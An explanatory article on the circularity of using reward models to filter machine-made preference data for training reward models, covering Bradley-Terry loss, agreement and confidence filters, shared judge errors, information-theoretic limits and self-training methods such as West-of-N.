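# Circularity in using a reward model to filter data for training a reward model

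## How reward models are trained and where the loop appears

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how much people would prefer that answer. Developers of language models train one to stand in for human graders, because nobody can write down a formula for a tactful or helpful reply and no company can have a person grade every reply that a language model writes during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, its best-known use, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also lists picking out good examples for fine-tuning a language model and ranking candidate answers to a user's prompt as uses.

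Reward models learn from comparisons between answers. Machines now produce many of these comparisons, and some are wrong, so a developer wants to remove the wrong ones before training. The obvious tool for this is a good reward model, but that is what the developer is trying to build. The harm from this circularity depends largely on where the filtering model comes from.

### Preference pairs and the loss

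Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen (better) and the other as rejected (worse). In an example from *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says that light interacts "with the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the scattering answer. Lambert stresses in the course textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the label is only relative. Both answers in a pair can be wrong, or both right, and the model can still learn from a sound judgment about which is better.

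To get from comparisons to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p > 0 and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). If we write each strength as e raised to a score r and divide top and bottom by the winner's strength, only the difference between the scores remains:

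P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a reward model gives the scattering answer 1.2 and the vague answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the predicted chance that a person would pick the scattering answer is 69%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability, so a single score means little without the score of another answer to the same prompt. The formula also assumes that one number per answer can account for every comparison, which rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The formula is a convenient approximation that has worked well enough to remain in use.

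To build the reward model, a developer usually takes an existing language model and adds a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Training then adjusts the model to shrink this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

For the sky pair the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, and a wider gap in the same direction would bring it closer to zero. If someone mislabels the pair by marking the vague answer as chosen, and the scores stay the same, the probability of the label falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a pair pushes on the score gap. Its size is one minus the probability of the label, or 0.31 for the correctly labelled pair and 0.69 for the mislabelled one. The mislabelled pair therefore pushes more than twice as hard, in the wrong direction, and the push gets stronger the wider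 the margin by which the model already ranks the two answers correctly. This gives developers good reason to remove mislabelled pairs from the training data.

### Why machines make the comparisons

Human comparisons are expensive and slow to collect. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, each one costs at least $1 and sometimes more than $10, while a comparison by a strong language model costs less than a cent. Lambert says a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor counts as small, and that a typical contract delivers weekly batches for six weeks, with buyers expecting to throw out a larger share of the early ones. Many new teams skip human data altogether.

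Delay also matters because comparisons are most useful when they concern on-policy answers, meaning answers sampled from the language model that the reward model will later help to train. Language models differ in how they phrase answers and what mistakes they make, so a reward model trained without the current model's answers may score them badly. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) found that answers sampled from their language model were orders of magnitude more likely under that model than the answers in the human comparison data. Human labels that take weeks to collect may concern answers from a model that its developers have since replaced, while a machine can sample and label fresh answers whenever the model changes.

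Synthetic preference data, meaning preference pairs whose answers, labels or both come from a machine, is appealing because it is cheaper than human data. The labels often come from a judge, a general language model prompted to say which of two answers is better. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. Human errors and disagreements are more or less random, so they partly cancel over many pairs. But a judge biased toward long answers will reward length on every pair where the answers differ in length. Lambert notes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, despite its higher cost.

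### From prompts to a trained reward model

A pipeline for synthetic preference data usually has five steps.

1. **Prompts.** The developer collects questions and instructions from users or public datasets, or has a language model invent them.
2. **Answers.** One or more language models write at least two answers to each prompt. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, all from different models.
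3. **Labels.** A person, a judge or a fixed rule decides which answer is better. For UltraFeedback the language model GPT-4 rated every answer. Pace and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs by taking the top-rated answer as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected.
4. **Filter.** A rule or model decides which pairs stay in the training set.
5. **Training.** The target reward model, the new model that all this work is for, learns from the surviving pairs through the loss above.

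*PADMÉ* (2026), which generates preference pairs for testing automatic evaluators of AI agents, directly measures the effect of the fourth step, filtering. Human annotators judged 150 of its pairs. Their majority vote matched the machine's label on 73.3% of the pairs before filtering and on 84.6% of those that passed the filters. The sample is small, and the filters were imprecise. One of them rejected ten pairs, eight of which had the right label according to the same vote.

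On a much larger scale, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources, and trained its main reward models on a curated 26 million. In a test on an earlier version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model beyond its starting point, while adding curated pairs kept improving it. The improvement cannot be credited to filtering alone, because the curation also included new labels from language models prompted with human-labelled examples. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that more data will compensate for bad labels.

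### Two filter rules

Most filters that use a scoring model follow one of two rules. An agreement filter keeps a pair only when the scoring model also ranks the chosen answer higher. A confidence filter keeps a pair only when the model scores one answer far enough above the other. In practice, a probability such as σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) must reach some threshold τ.

In the sky pair, the scattering answer is marked as chosen, and the filter scores it 1.2 and the other answer 0.4. The agreement filter keeps the pair because 1.2 is greater than 0.4. A confidence filter with τ = 0.6 also keeps it, because the probability of the marked answer is 0.69. With τ = 0.8, the confidence filter discards the pair even though the label is right and the filter ranks the answers correctly. The gap between the scores would have to be about 1.39 for the filter to keep it. If the label is reversed, the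 probability of the marked answer is 0.31 and both rules discard the pair.

An agreement filter is a confidence filter with its threshold at 0.5, because under Bradley-Terry the probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when the chosen answer has the higher score. Liu and colleagues keep a pair without further checks when their best reward model so far gives its label a probability above 0.5, and send the remaining pairs to language models to be judged again. Raising the threshold leaves fewer wrong labels but also removes correctly labelled pairs whose answers have similar scores. Pace and colleagues set their threshold as a quantile, keeping the pairs with the highest confidence, and chose it by performance on validation data.

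Some confidence filters ignore the existing label and supply their own. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) does this in one part of its training, with a threshold τ from 0.5 up to 1. If the probability for the first answer is at least τ, the first answer counts as the winner, and if it is at most 1 − τ, the second does. That part of the calculation leaves out pairs in between. With τ = 0.6, such a rule would correct the mislabelled sky pair instead of discarding it.

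### The loop

The arithmetic so far assumed that the filter scores the scattering answer higher. Suppose instead that it has learned to score a chatty tone highly, and gives the vague answer 1.2 and the scattering answer 0.4. The agreement filter now discards the correctly labelled pair and keeps the mislabelled one. The rule is still the same, and its output would not reveal the error.

To remove bad pairs, the filter must already rank answers well, which is what the developer is training the new reward model to do. A developer who already has a good enough filter may not need another reward model. A new one can still be useful if the existing model is too large or slow to score every answer during reinforcement learning, or if it ranks answers well in general but poorly when they come from the current language model. In the second case, though, the existing model may also filter poorly,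 because the pairs often consist of the current language model's answers.

Filtering data for the language model itself is not circular, because the language model is learning to write answers and the filter can already rank them. In rejection sampling, which Lambert's lecture describes as the simplest thing to do with a reward model, the language model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, a reward model already trained on other data scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the language model on the best. *FineInstructions* (2026) has the same one-way structure but uses an off-the-shelf judge instead of a reward model. The judge rates synthetic instructions and answers from 1 to 5, and only those rated at least 4 are used to train a language model. The language model may well inherit the filter's faults, however.

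The same operation can select training data for a language model or for another reward model. Best-of-N sampling generates N answers to a prompt and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Pace and colleagues took this technique, already familiar from language model training, and applied it to reward models. They sampled 64 answers per prompt, used an existing preference model to find the best and the worst, and made those two a new preference pair. Training a reward model on such pairs creates a loop, because one reward model's scores select the training data for another.

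### Where the filter comes from

How tightly it closes depends on the filter's relation to the target reward model, and there are three cases.

The filter can be the model being trained or an earlier version of it. Pace and colleagues train a base preference model on an initial set of comparisons, have it label new pairs, filter those pairs by its confidence, and train the next reward model on both the old and new pairs. This is a form of self-training, in which a model is trained on labels that it or an earlier version of it produced. They say the approach depends heavily on the base model, because an imperfect one will often label pairs wrongly. In the *Metadata-Free* method, the dependence is more direct because the model being trained computes the probabilities used to filter its own judgments.

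The filter can also be a model trained on other data. If the developer uses that model unchanged, it is a borrowed filter. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case, the ALMoST project, which kept a synthetic comparison only if a reward model trained on data from the question-and-answer site StackExchange ranked the two responses in the same order. This filter learned to rank from data outside the synthetic pairs, but that data came from another domain, so its rankings may not be reliable for those pairs.

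Instead of a reward model, the filter can be a judge, a classifier for some narrower property, or a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that score whole sequences of an agent's actions, uses a panel of judges to score each sequence and builds pairs from the scores. A separate judging pass then compares the two sequences in each pair directly and keeps only pairs with a consistent verdict, so the benchmark filters by agreement without using a reward model. But a judge still has to rank answers, so replacing the reward model with a judge does not by itself supply the ranking ability that the reward model lacks.

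Working pipelines mix these cases. For one of their filters, Liu and colleagues trained a separate "gold" reward model only on pairs that people had verified. A pair passed if its original label matched the gold model's ranking and also matched either the language model judges or the best reward model so far, which was an earlier version of the target model. About 5 million pairs passed.

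## Why a filter must know something the labels do not

Whether an agreement filter makes the data cleaner depends on how often the label and the filter's ranking are both wrong about the same pair.

### How clean the kept labels are

Let p be the share of labels that are right. Let a be the chance that the filter agrees with a right label, and b the chance that it agrees with a wrong one. A share pa of all pairs then have a right label and pass the filter, while a share (1 − p)b have a wrong label and pass anyway. So

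share of kept labels that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The formula is easier to read as odds. Before filtering, the odds that a label is right are p to 1 − p, and filtering multiplies them by a/b. The kept labels are cleaner than the original ones only if a is greater than b.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs with p = 0.70, so 700 labels are right and 300 are wrong. The filter ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and its mistakes are independent of the labeller's. Its ranking matches 525 of the right labels. It matches a wrong label only when the ranking is also wrong, which happens on 75 of the 300. The filter therefore keeps 600 pairs, and 87.5% of their labels are right.

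Now suppose the filter tends to fail on the same pairs as the labeller, so that b rises to 0.60 while a stays at 0.75. The filter keeps 180 wrong labels instead of 75, and only 74.5% of the kept labels are right. The developer discards 295 pairs to gain 4.5 percentage points in label accuracy. The comparison with the independent filter is a little unfair, because this filter ranks only 64.5% of all pairs correctly. For its accuracy to stay at 75%, a has to rise to 0.90. Then 77.8% of the kept labels are right, which is still almost ten points below the independent filter's result.

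| Filter | a | b | Pairs kept | Kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 75% accurate | 0.75 | 0.25 | 60% | 87.5% |
| Shared errors, 64.5% accurate | 0.75 | 0.60 | 70.5% | 74.5% |
| Shared errors, 75% accurate | 0.90 | 0.60 | 81% | 77.8% |
| Copy of the labeller | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 70% |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 70% |

A filter can help only if it is right on some of the pairs that the labeller gets wrong. A copy of the labeller is as accurate as the labels, but it is useless as a filter because it approves all of them. Independence from the labeller is not enough either, since a coin flip is fully independent but only discards half the data at random.

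A filter can improve the labels even if it is less accurate than they are. Suppose 70% of the labels are right, and a filter whose errors are independent of the labels' errors is right 60% of the time. Keeping only the pairs where the two agree leaves 54% of the data, and 77.8% of the kept labels are right. If more than half the labels are right, a filter that is more accurate than the labels always improves them at least slightly. This is because a filter that keeps right labels no more often than wrong ones can't be more accurate than the labels.

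Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) use the same two probabilities, under other symbols, in *Beyond Model Collapse*, a paper on training with filtered machine-made labels. For an idealised classification problem with unlimited data, they prove that the trained model learns the right rule if more than half of the kept labels are right, and the opposite rule if fewer are. By that standard, labels that are 70% right need no filter. With finite data, though, their experiments show that adding more does not always make up for bad labels. They trained a small model to compute eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix, from another model's answers. Even with 10 million unfiltered answers, it did worse than the model that had produced them. A filter that kept every correct answer and roughly half of the wrong ones was enough for the small model to match the model that had produced the answers.

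### Shared errors

The value of b depends on shared errors, the mistakes that the filter and the source of the labels make on the same pairs. With only two answers to choose from, two graders who are both wrong must pick the same answer, so every pair on which both fail passes the filter. How often this happens follows from a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use to study one model checking another:

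share of pairs on which both are wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁)) √(e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is zero and only the first term remains. Dividing the result by the labeller's error rate gives b. For the labeller and the 75% accurate filter above, b is about 0.25 + 0.66ρ.

Real models' errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families compare answers in 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.44. If the labeller and filter in the example had that correlation, b would be 0.54 and a would be 0.87. Filtering would leave 79% of the kept labels right, a gain of 9 points instead of 17.5. This is a rough guide, because Kohli's judges were much more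 accurate than the labeller in the example, and less accurate graders may share more or fewer of their errors.

Adding more judges does not solve the problem. Kohli calculated that the nine judges together carried about as much information as two independent ones. In another test, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging reduces the errors peculiar to one judge but not the errors that all the judges make.

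Taking the filter from a different company than the labeller reduces shared errors less than one would expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models assess true and false claims, and read the models' verdicts from their internal states. With one way of reading the verdicts, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way, that share rose slightly. In the running example, the same drop in correlation would raise the share of right labels from 80.3% to 82.0%. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors consisted of judges from different companies.

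*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differ. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Upgrading both the labeller and the filter therefore reduces each one's error rate, but the remaining errors are more likely to be shared.

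Choosing a filter by how well it performs the task is also risky. Feng and colleagues had the language model Llama-2 write news summaries and then trained it further on a selection of them. Filtering with Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as random selection, while Llama-2's own selection worked better. The summaries covered many articles outside the set that Llama-2 had first trained on, and Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to these new articles, from which the model could pick the ones it handled well. A preference dataset with fresh prompts may offer a similar benefit, but that benefit would come from the prompts and would not show that the filter had found the wrong labels.

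The developer cannot detect shared errors from the number of pairs the filter keeps. The filter keeps about 77% of pairs when the labels are 70% right, the filter is 75% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.44. It also keeps about 77% when the labels are 89% right and the filter is 85% accurate, with independent errors. But 79% of the kept labels are right in the first case, compared with 98% in the second. Gorbett and colleagues prove more generally that if two models consistently make the same mistake, it is impossible to tell from their verdicts alone whether they share an error or agree on the truth. Across three of their datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs gold labels, which are preference labels that people have checked and that serve as the reference.

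### What the target model would throw away

An agreement filter run by the target reward model also drops the pairs that would change the target's score gaps most, a problem that the share of correct labels does not measure. If the target already scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, it gives the label a probability of 0.88. The filter keeps this pair, but the pair's gradient on the score gap has a weight of only 0.12, one minus that probability. If the target scores the chosen answer 1 point below the rejected one, the probability is 0.27 and the weight is 0.73, about six times as large, but the filter drops the pair.

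The same holds for any scores. With an agreement filter, the target keeps only pairs with a weight below 0.5. With a confidence filter at τ = 0.8, it keeps only pairs with a weight of at most 0.2.

Many of the dropped pairs are mislabelled, but many are not. Suppose the target is the independent, 75% accurate filter from the first example. It drops 400 of the 1,000 pairs, of which 225 have wrong labels and 175 have right labels that the target ranks the wrong way round. Those 175 pairs could have directly corrected its mistakes, but it cannot distinguish them from the other 225. The 75 wrong labels it keeps all match its own mistakes. Although 87.5% of the kept labels are right, none contradicts the target's existing rankings. An outside filter with the same accuracy would also discard 175 right labels, but they would not all be on pairs that the target gets wrong.

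The size of an update depends on its weight, but *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that it also grows with the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. If the model wrongly ranks two nearly identical programs, one with a bug, the update may be smaller than for two very different answers that it ranks correctly. The comparison between 0.12 and 0.73 therefore applies to pairs that are otherwise alike.

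The argument is also weaker when an earlier version does the filtering and the developer trains the new model from scratch. The new model starts with small score gaps, so most pairs begin with a weight near 0.5 and it has plenty to learn. But it learns to rank the filtered pairs as the earlier version did. None of those pairs corrects the old ranking, so any improvement has to come from how the new model generalises to other pairs.

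### Closed and open loops

The arithmetic so far covers one round of filtering. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) covers repeated rounds of a model learning from machine-made data. It uses mutual information, I(X;Z), which measures in bits how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. For a reward model, X would be which answers people prefer, and Z would be the trained model.

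Let D be the training data. If training has no access to X except through D, a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

Training can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any that the data lacks. The proof is short. The information that D and Z jointly hold about X can be counted in either order:

I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(X;Z|D) is the information about X that the model would add for someone who already had the data. It is zero because the model came from the data and some random numbers. The last term, I(X;D|Z), is the information about X in the data that the model does not capture. It cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

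In what Li and colleagues call a closed loop, the model at round t, written Z_t, produces data, the next model trains on that data, and nothing else enters. The same theorem then gives I(X;Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X;Z_t), so the model's information about X can stay level or fall. Sampling more answers does not change this, since random sampling brings variety and no news about what people prefer. An open loop has an outside signal S, such as a checker or a fixed set of human rules, that affects which data survives. The limit then becomes

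I(X;Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S|Z_t)

The extra term is the information about X that the signal can add to what the model already has. This is the most the model can gain, and with poor training it may gain much less.

Filtering a single dataset fits the same scheme. If D is the set of labelled pairs and S is the filter's verdicts, the extra term is I(X;S|D). It is zero for the coin flip, which has no information about preferences, and for the copy of the labeller, because D already contains its verdicts. It is positive for the independent filter.

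Few reward model pipelines are completely closed to outside information. When the target filters labels from a judge, the judge still supplies such information, and the main problem is that the target discards the information that would help it most. Even in the self-training method of Pace and colleagues, the original comparisons kept in the training set may contain information that the first model did not learn, so the bound allows some improvement.

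The signal must also keep coming from outside the target. If a developer retrains the filter each round on the target's verdicts, the filter gradually becomes a function of the target, and I(X;S|Z_t) shrinks towards zero. This dependence makes the pipeline circular, even though it still has two models. Li and colleagues therefore want the signal to stay stable from round to round. The inequality does not strictly require a frozen filter, because one that changes in response to new human labels would still bring in information. A fixed filter also has a limited amount of information to add. Once the target has learned all of it, the extra term is zero again, and further rounds may mostly teach the target the filter's biases.

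Li and colleagues saw this drift in their own work. They trained a judge to assess whether answers met a set of requirements, such as being concise or following a requested format. One version had no list of requirements and had to infer them from the conversation. When they repeatedly trained this version on its own earlier verdicts, it accepted fewer answers each round until it rejected nearly all of them, even though the answers stayed the same. Its criticisms looked plausible in every round, so nothing inside the loop revealed the problem.

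The example is suggestive, but the account leaves out important details. Li and colleagues do not name the model or give its size, the number of rounds or the acceptance rates, and they report no matching run with a fixed list of requirements. The inequality also does not explain why the judge became harsher rather than more lenient. The same drift might do less damage in a reward model trained on pairs, because lowering every score by the same amount would not change any ranking. Drift is more worrying when it favours some kinds of answer over others.

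A model that gets worse over several rounds is not by itself evidence for the inequality. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, prove the same result for language models that write their own questions and learn from answering them. In their 15-round test on mathematics, accuracy peaked in round 4 and later fell. But that test checked answers against the ground truth, so the loop was open and the inequality allowed further improvement. They attribute the decline to the new questions and answers, which after the first few rounds contained little that the previous round's had not. They also note that the inequality does not describe how a model uses its information or when that information runs out.

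### Information held and accuracy shown

The inequality limits how much information a model holds, while developers care about how often it ranks answers correctly. Even a simple filter can carry information about which labels are right and still make the data less accurate if it is used the wrong way. Suppose 70% of labels are right, and a filter shares the labeller's biases so strongly that it agrees with 70% of the right labels and 80% of the wrong ones. Disagreement is then a sign that a label is right, so keeping only the pairs on which the filter disagrees would leave 77.8% of the labels right. Keeping only the pairs on which it agrees would leave 67.1% right, which is worse than using no filter. The developer would need gold labels to know which pairs to keep.

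For the same reason, a closed loop can make a model more accurate by making better use of information it already has. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had a judge score 1,000 answers 16 times each, and only 24% of the answers received the same verdicts on every requirement all 16 times. A developer could take the majority verdict on each answer and train the judge to give that verdict in a single scoring. This would make a single verdict more reliable without outside information, because taking the majority would cancel out much of the random variation. Training would also reinforce any bias present in all 16 scorings.

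Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of improvement sharpening. They accept that self-training cannot create information, but argue that it can bring out knowledge that is otherwise hard to reach. In their tests, a language model often did better when it sampled 50 answers and kept the one to which it assigned the highest probability than when it chose the most likely next word at each step. The benefit depends on the task. In the eigenvalue experiments of Feng and colleagues, the model often generated a correct answer but failed to select it. A search that kept 50 candidate answers found a correct one for 60.4% of problems, but the candidate the model ranked highest was correct for only 19.2%, slightly less often than the answer it gave without any search.

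Sharpening works for language models because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A reward model lacks this advantage, since judging is the skill it needs to improve. Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, argues that self-correction typically fails when checking is about as noisy as producing, and advises developers to strengthen the checker first. But the best and worst of 64 answers are usually further apart than two answers picked at random, and a reward model that ranks these easier pairs correctly may learn from them how to rank closer ones. Some teams have measured gains from self-training, so reward models do seem to have some knowledge that they don't fully use when judging.

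The inequality can also seem too pessimistic because mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an enemy's encrypted messages, which contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. Computation can make that information usable without adding to it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games without learning from human games. By the standard definitions of information, it learned almost nothing, because the rules of the game already determined everything it found out.

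AlphaZero could improve so much through computation alone because the rules of its games determine who won. A reward model has no equivalent rule for which of two answers people prefer. If it has learned to score a chatty tone above a correct explanation of why the sky is blue, and nothing else it has learned contradicts this, more rounds of training on its own outputs will not reveal the mistake.

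## Training a reward model on its own selections

Several teams have improved their reward models through self-training, even though a closed loop adds no information about what people prefer. In self-training, a model trains on pseudo-labels, which are labels it has assigned to unlabelled examples. Pace and colleagues provide the clearest test because they ran their method, West-of-N, alongside simpler forms of self-training on the same data.

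### How West-of-N makes a pair

The name "West-of-N" combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". In one set of experiments, Pace and colleagues use 64,000 pairs of machine-written summaries of Reddit posts, with human judgements of which summary in each pair is better. They train a base model on half of this data. They keep only the posts from the other half, and a language model writes 64 new summaries of each.

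The base model then compares the summaries in a knockout tournament, starting with 32 random pairings. It compares the winners with each other until one summary has won every comparison, and does the same with the losers until one has lost every comparison. These two summaries become the new pair. The tournament takes 94 comparisons per post, whereas comparing every possible pair would take 2,016.

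Two optional filters come next: a confidence filter, and one that drops pairs whose two summaries have a low combined probability under the language model. The second is useful because a search for extremes tends to turn up unusual summaries, while the target reward model will mostly score ordinary ones. Finally, the target trains on equal numbers of human pairs and new pairs.

### A guarantee and its assumptions

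Pace and colleagues prove that the new labels are probably right if the base model is accurate enough. Let P\*(a beats b) be the true probability that people prefer answer a to answer b, and P(a beats b) the base model's estimate. Suppose the estimate is within ε of the true probability for every prompt and every pair of answers. Then, as N grows, the label on the selected pair is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε.

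The proof takes three steps. Let "best" and "worst" be the selected answers, and let a and b be any two other answers to the same prompt.

P\*(best beats worst) ≥ P(best beats worst) − ε

P(best beats worst) ≥ P(a beats b)

P(a beats b) ≥ P\*(a beats b) − ε

The first and third lines use the error bound. The second holds because the method selects the pair with the highest estimate. Together they give P\*(best beats worst) ≥ P\*(a beats b) − 2ε. If people's preference is certain for some pair, its P\* is 1, and the result follows.

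The same steps work for a finite sample if a and b come from it. A larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a pair with an obvious winner, but doesn't make the base model more accurate. If people would pick the better answer in the clearest available pair 95% of the time, and ε is 0.1, the selected label is right with probability at least 0.75. The theorem assumes a pair on which everyone would agree, which is an idealisation, because a language model that writes 64 similar summaries may never produce one.

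The error bound is a much stronger assumption because it has to hold for every pair, so good average accuracy is not enough. Suppose the base model that has learned to score a chatty tone highly gives the vague answer about the blue sky a 90% chance of beating the correct one, when people would give it 10%. The error on that pair is 0.8, so ε is at least 0.8 and the guarantee falls below zero. The selection step makes this worse because it picks the pair with the highest estimate out of 2,016 possible pairs, and that estimate is likely to be too high.

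Pace and colleagues recognised this danger and expected that label quality might eventually fall as N grew, but they saw no fall up to N = 64. When GPT-4 checked the labels, their accuracy kept rising with N and exceeded that of the most confidently labelled human pairs. This is reassuring, although GPT-4 may share some of the base model's biases.

### Results on summaries

The comparison below starts from a reward model trained on half the human data and adds three kinds of self-labelled pairs. The first two columns give accuracy on held-out human pairs. For the third column, each reward model selected the best of 64 summaries, and a separately trained evaluator compared that summary with a single one from the same language model.

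| Training data | All human pairs | High-confidence human pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| Plus self-training with N = 2 | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| Plus best against random | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| Plus best against worst (West-of-N) | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

Plain self-training, in which the language model writes two summaries and the base model labels them, made the reward model slightly less accurate. The base model has to label every pair, including those with no clear winner. An error of 0.1 is enough to reverse the label if people would prefer one summary 55% of the time, but not if they would prefer it 95% of the time. Sampling 64 summaries therefore has much the same effect as a strict confidence filter, except that it finds a clear pair for most prompts instead of discarding them.

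Pairing the best summary with a random one lowered accuracy further but improved the win rate, plausibly because the best-of-64 test depends on recognising very good summaries, which these pairs contain and the human pairs mostly do not. Each win rate comes from 1,000 prompts and has a sampling error of about one percentage point. The difference between 85.2% and 85.0% is within that error, but the rise to 90.4% is too large to be due to chance.

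The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret because the base model compares two answers directly, whereas the target has to score each answer alone to be usable in reinforcement learning. Models that compare answers directly are often more accurate. On the summaries, the base model's accuracy was 72.5%, the same as the target's after self-training. The target may therefore only have matched a better labeller trained on the same human pairs, which would be a case of sharpening. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the method still helped, by a smaller amount, when the base model also scored answers one at a time.

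West-of-N added up to 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, while doubling the human labels typically adds about one. Pace and colleagues attribute the difference to the new pairs being on-policy, unlike the human-labeled pairs.

Across six sets of starting data, the gains were larger when the base model was more accurate. The theorem predicts this, since a smaller ε means fewer wrong pseudo-labels. Self-training therefore helps less when the existing reward model is poor, which is a drawback for developers who turn to it for that reason. When a language model labelled the initial pairs, adding West-of-N gave a fully synthetic pipeline that performed about as well as one starting from human labels.

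Filtering the new pairs by confidence helped further, but in earlier work on the same kind of summaries, filtering human labels by confidence made the reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that the results differ because human data is scarce, so discarding any of it does harm, and because a person's label on a close pair gives information about human preferences that the base model's guess does not. A confidence filter that works for pseudo-labels may therefore not suit human labels.

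### Repeating the loop

Pace and colleagues also repeated the method for several rounds. Each new reward model became the next base model, and the new answers came from a language model that had since been trained with reinforcement learning. Half the training pairs were still human in every round. The accuracy gains on held-out human pairs shrank, but the reward models got better at picking the best of N answers.

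They attribute the difference to the source of the answers. The human test pairs stay the same while the language model changes, so each round trains the reward model on answers less like those in the test. The reward model is later used to score the new answers, and it improved at that. Accumulating errors would also lower accuracy on human pairs, so the explanation depends on the best-of-N results, which came from evaluators trained separately from the reward models.

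### Deciding which pseudo-labels to keep

Later methods start with fewer human labels or run on more unlabelled data, and each has some way of limiting wrong pseudo-labels. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on confidence thresholds. The method, SER, trains a first reward model on 15% of the labelled pairs and hides the labels on the rest. The model estimates the probability that each answer is good. At first, SER keeps a pair only if one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. Later it also accepts pairs in which both answers score high or both score low, as long as the gap between the scores is large enough. Training stops when too few pairs pass either test.

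With Llama 3 8B on a dataset of assistant conversations, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 68.6%, close to the 70.5% that the same model reached with all the labels. The average gain over four datasets and three models was 7.9 points. The first round helped most. The second, which added more pairs of the same easy kind, helped least, and in one case accuracy fell. Gains resumed in the third round, when the rule let in closer pairs. Keeping only obvious pairs limits errors, but the model soon has little left to learn from them.

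The gain seems to depend both on how noisy the pseudo-labels are and on how much the first model has left to learn from the dataset. SER's weakest starting models had more room to improve and often gained more than 10 points, which seems to contradict the finding that better base models gain more. On pairs from the programming site Stack Overflow, where the first Llama 3 8B model already matched the one trained on all the labels, SER added only 1.8 points.

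Huang and colleagues offer a proof that SER's accuracy never falls from one round to the next if the first model and its confident labels are both right more than half the time. The proof assumes that training on mostly correct labels improves a model. But a model's errors are not random, and a model that is right 70% of the time could get worse by training on labels that are right 60% of the time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's discussion that a rigorous analysis is still needed.

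A filter can also be too strict or too loose. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative reward model, which writes out its reasons before naming the better answer. In each of three rounds, the model labels about 750,000 unlabelled examples from StackExchange, and a confidence filter keeps 500,000. Results were worse when the filter kept 300,000, which left too little to learn from, or 700,000, which let in too many wrong labels.

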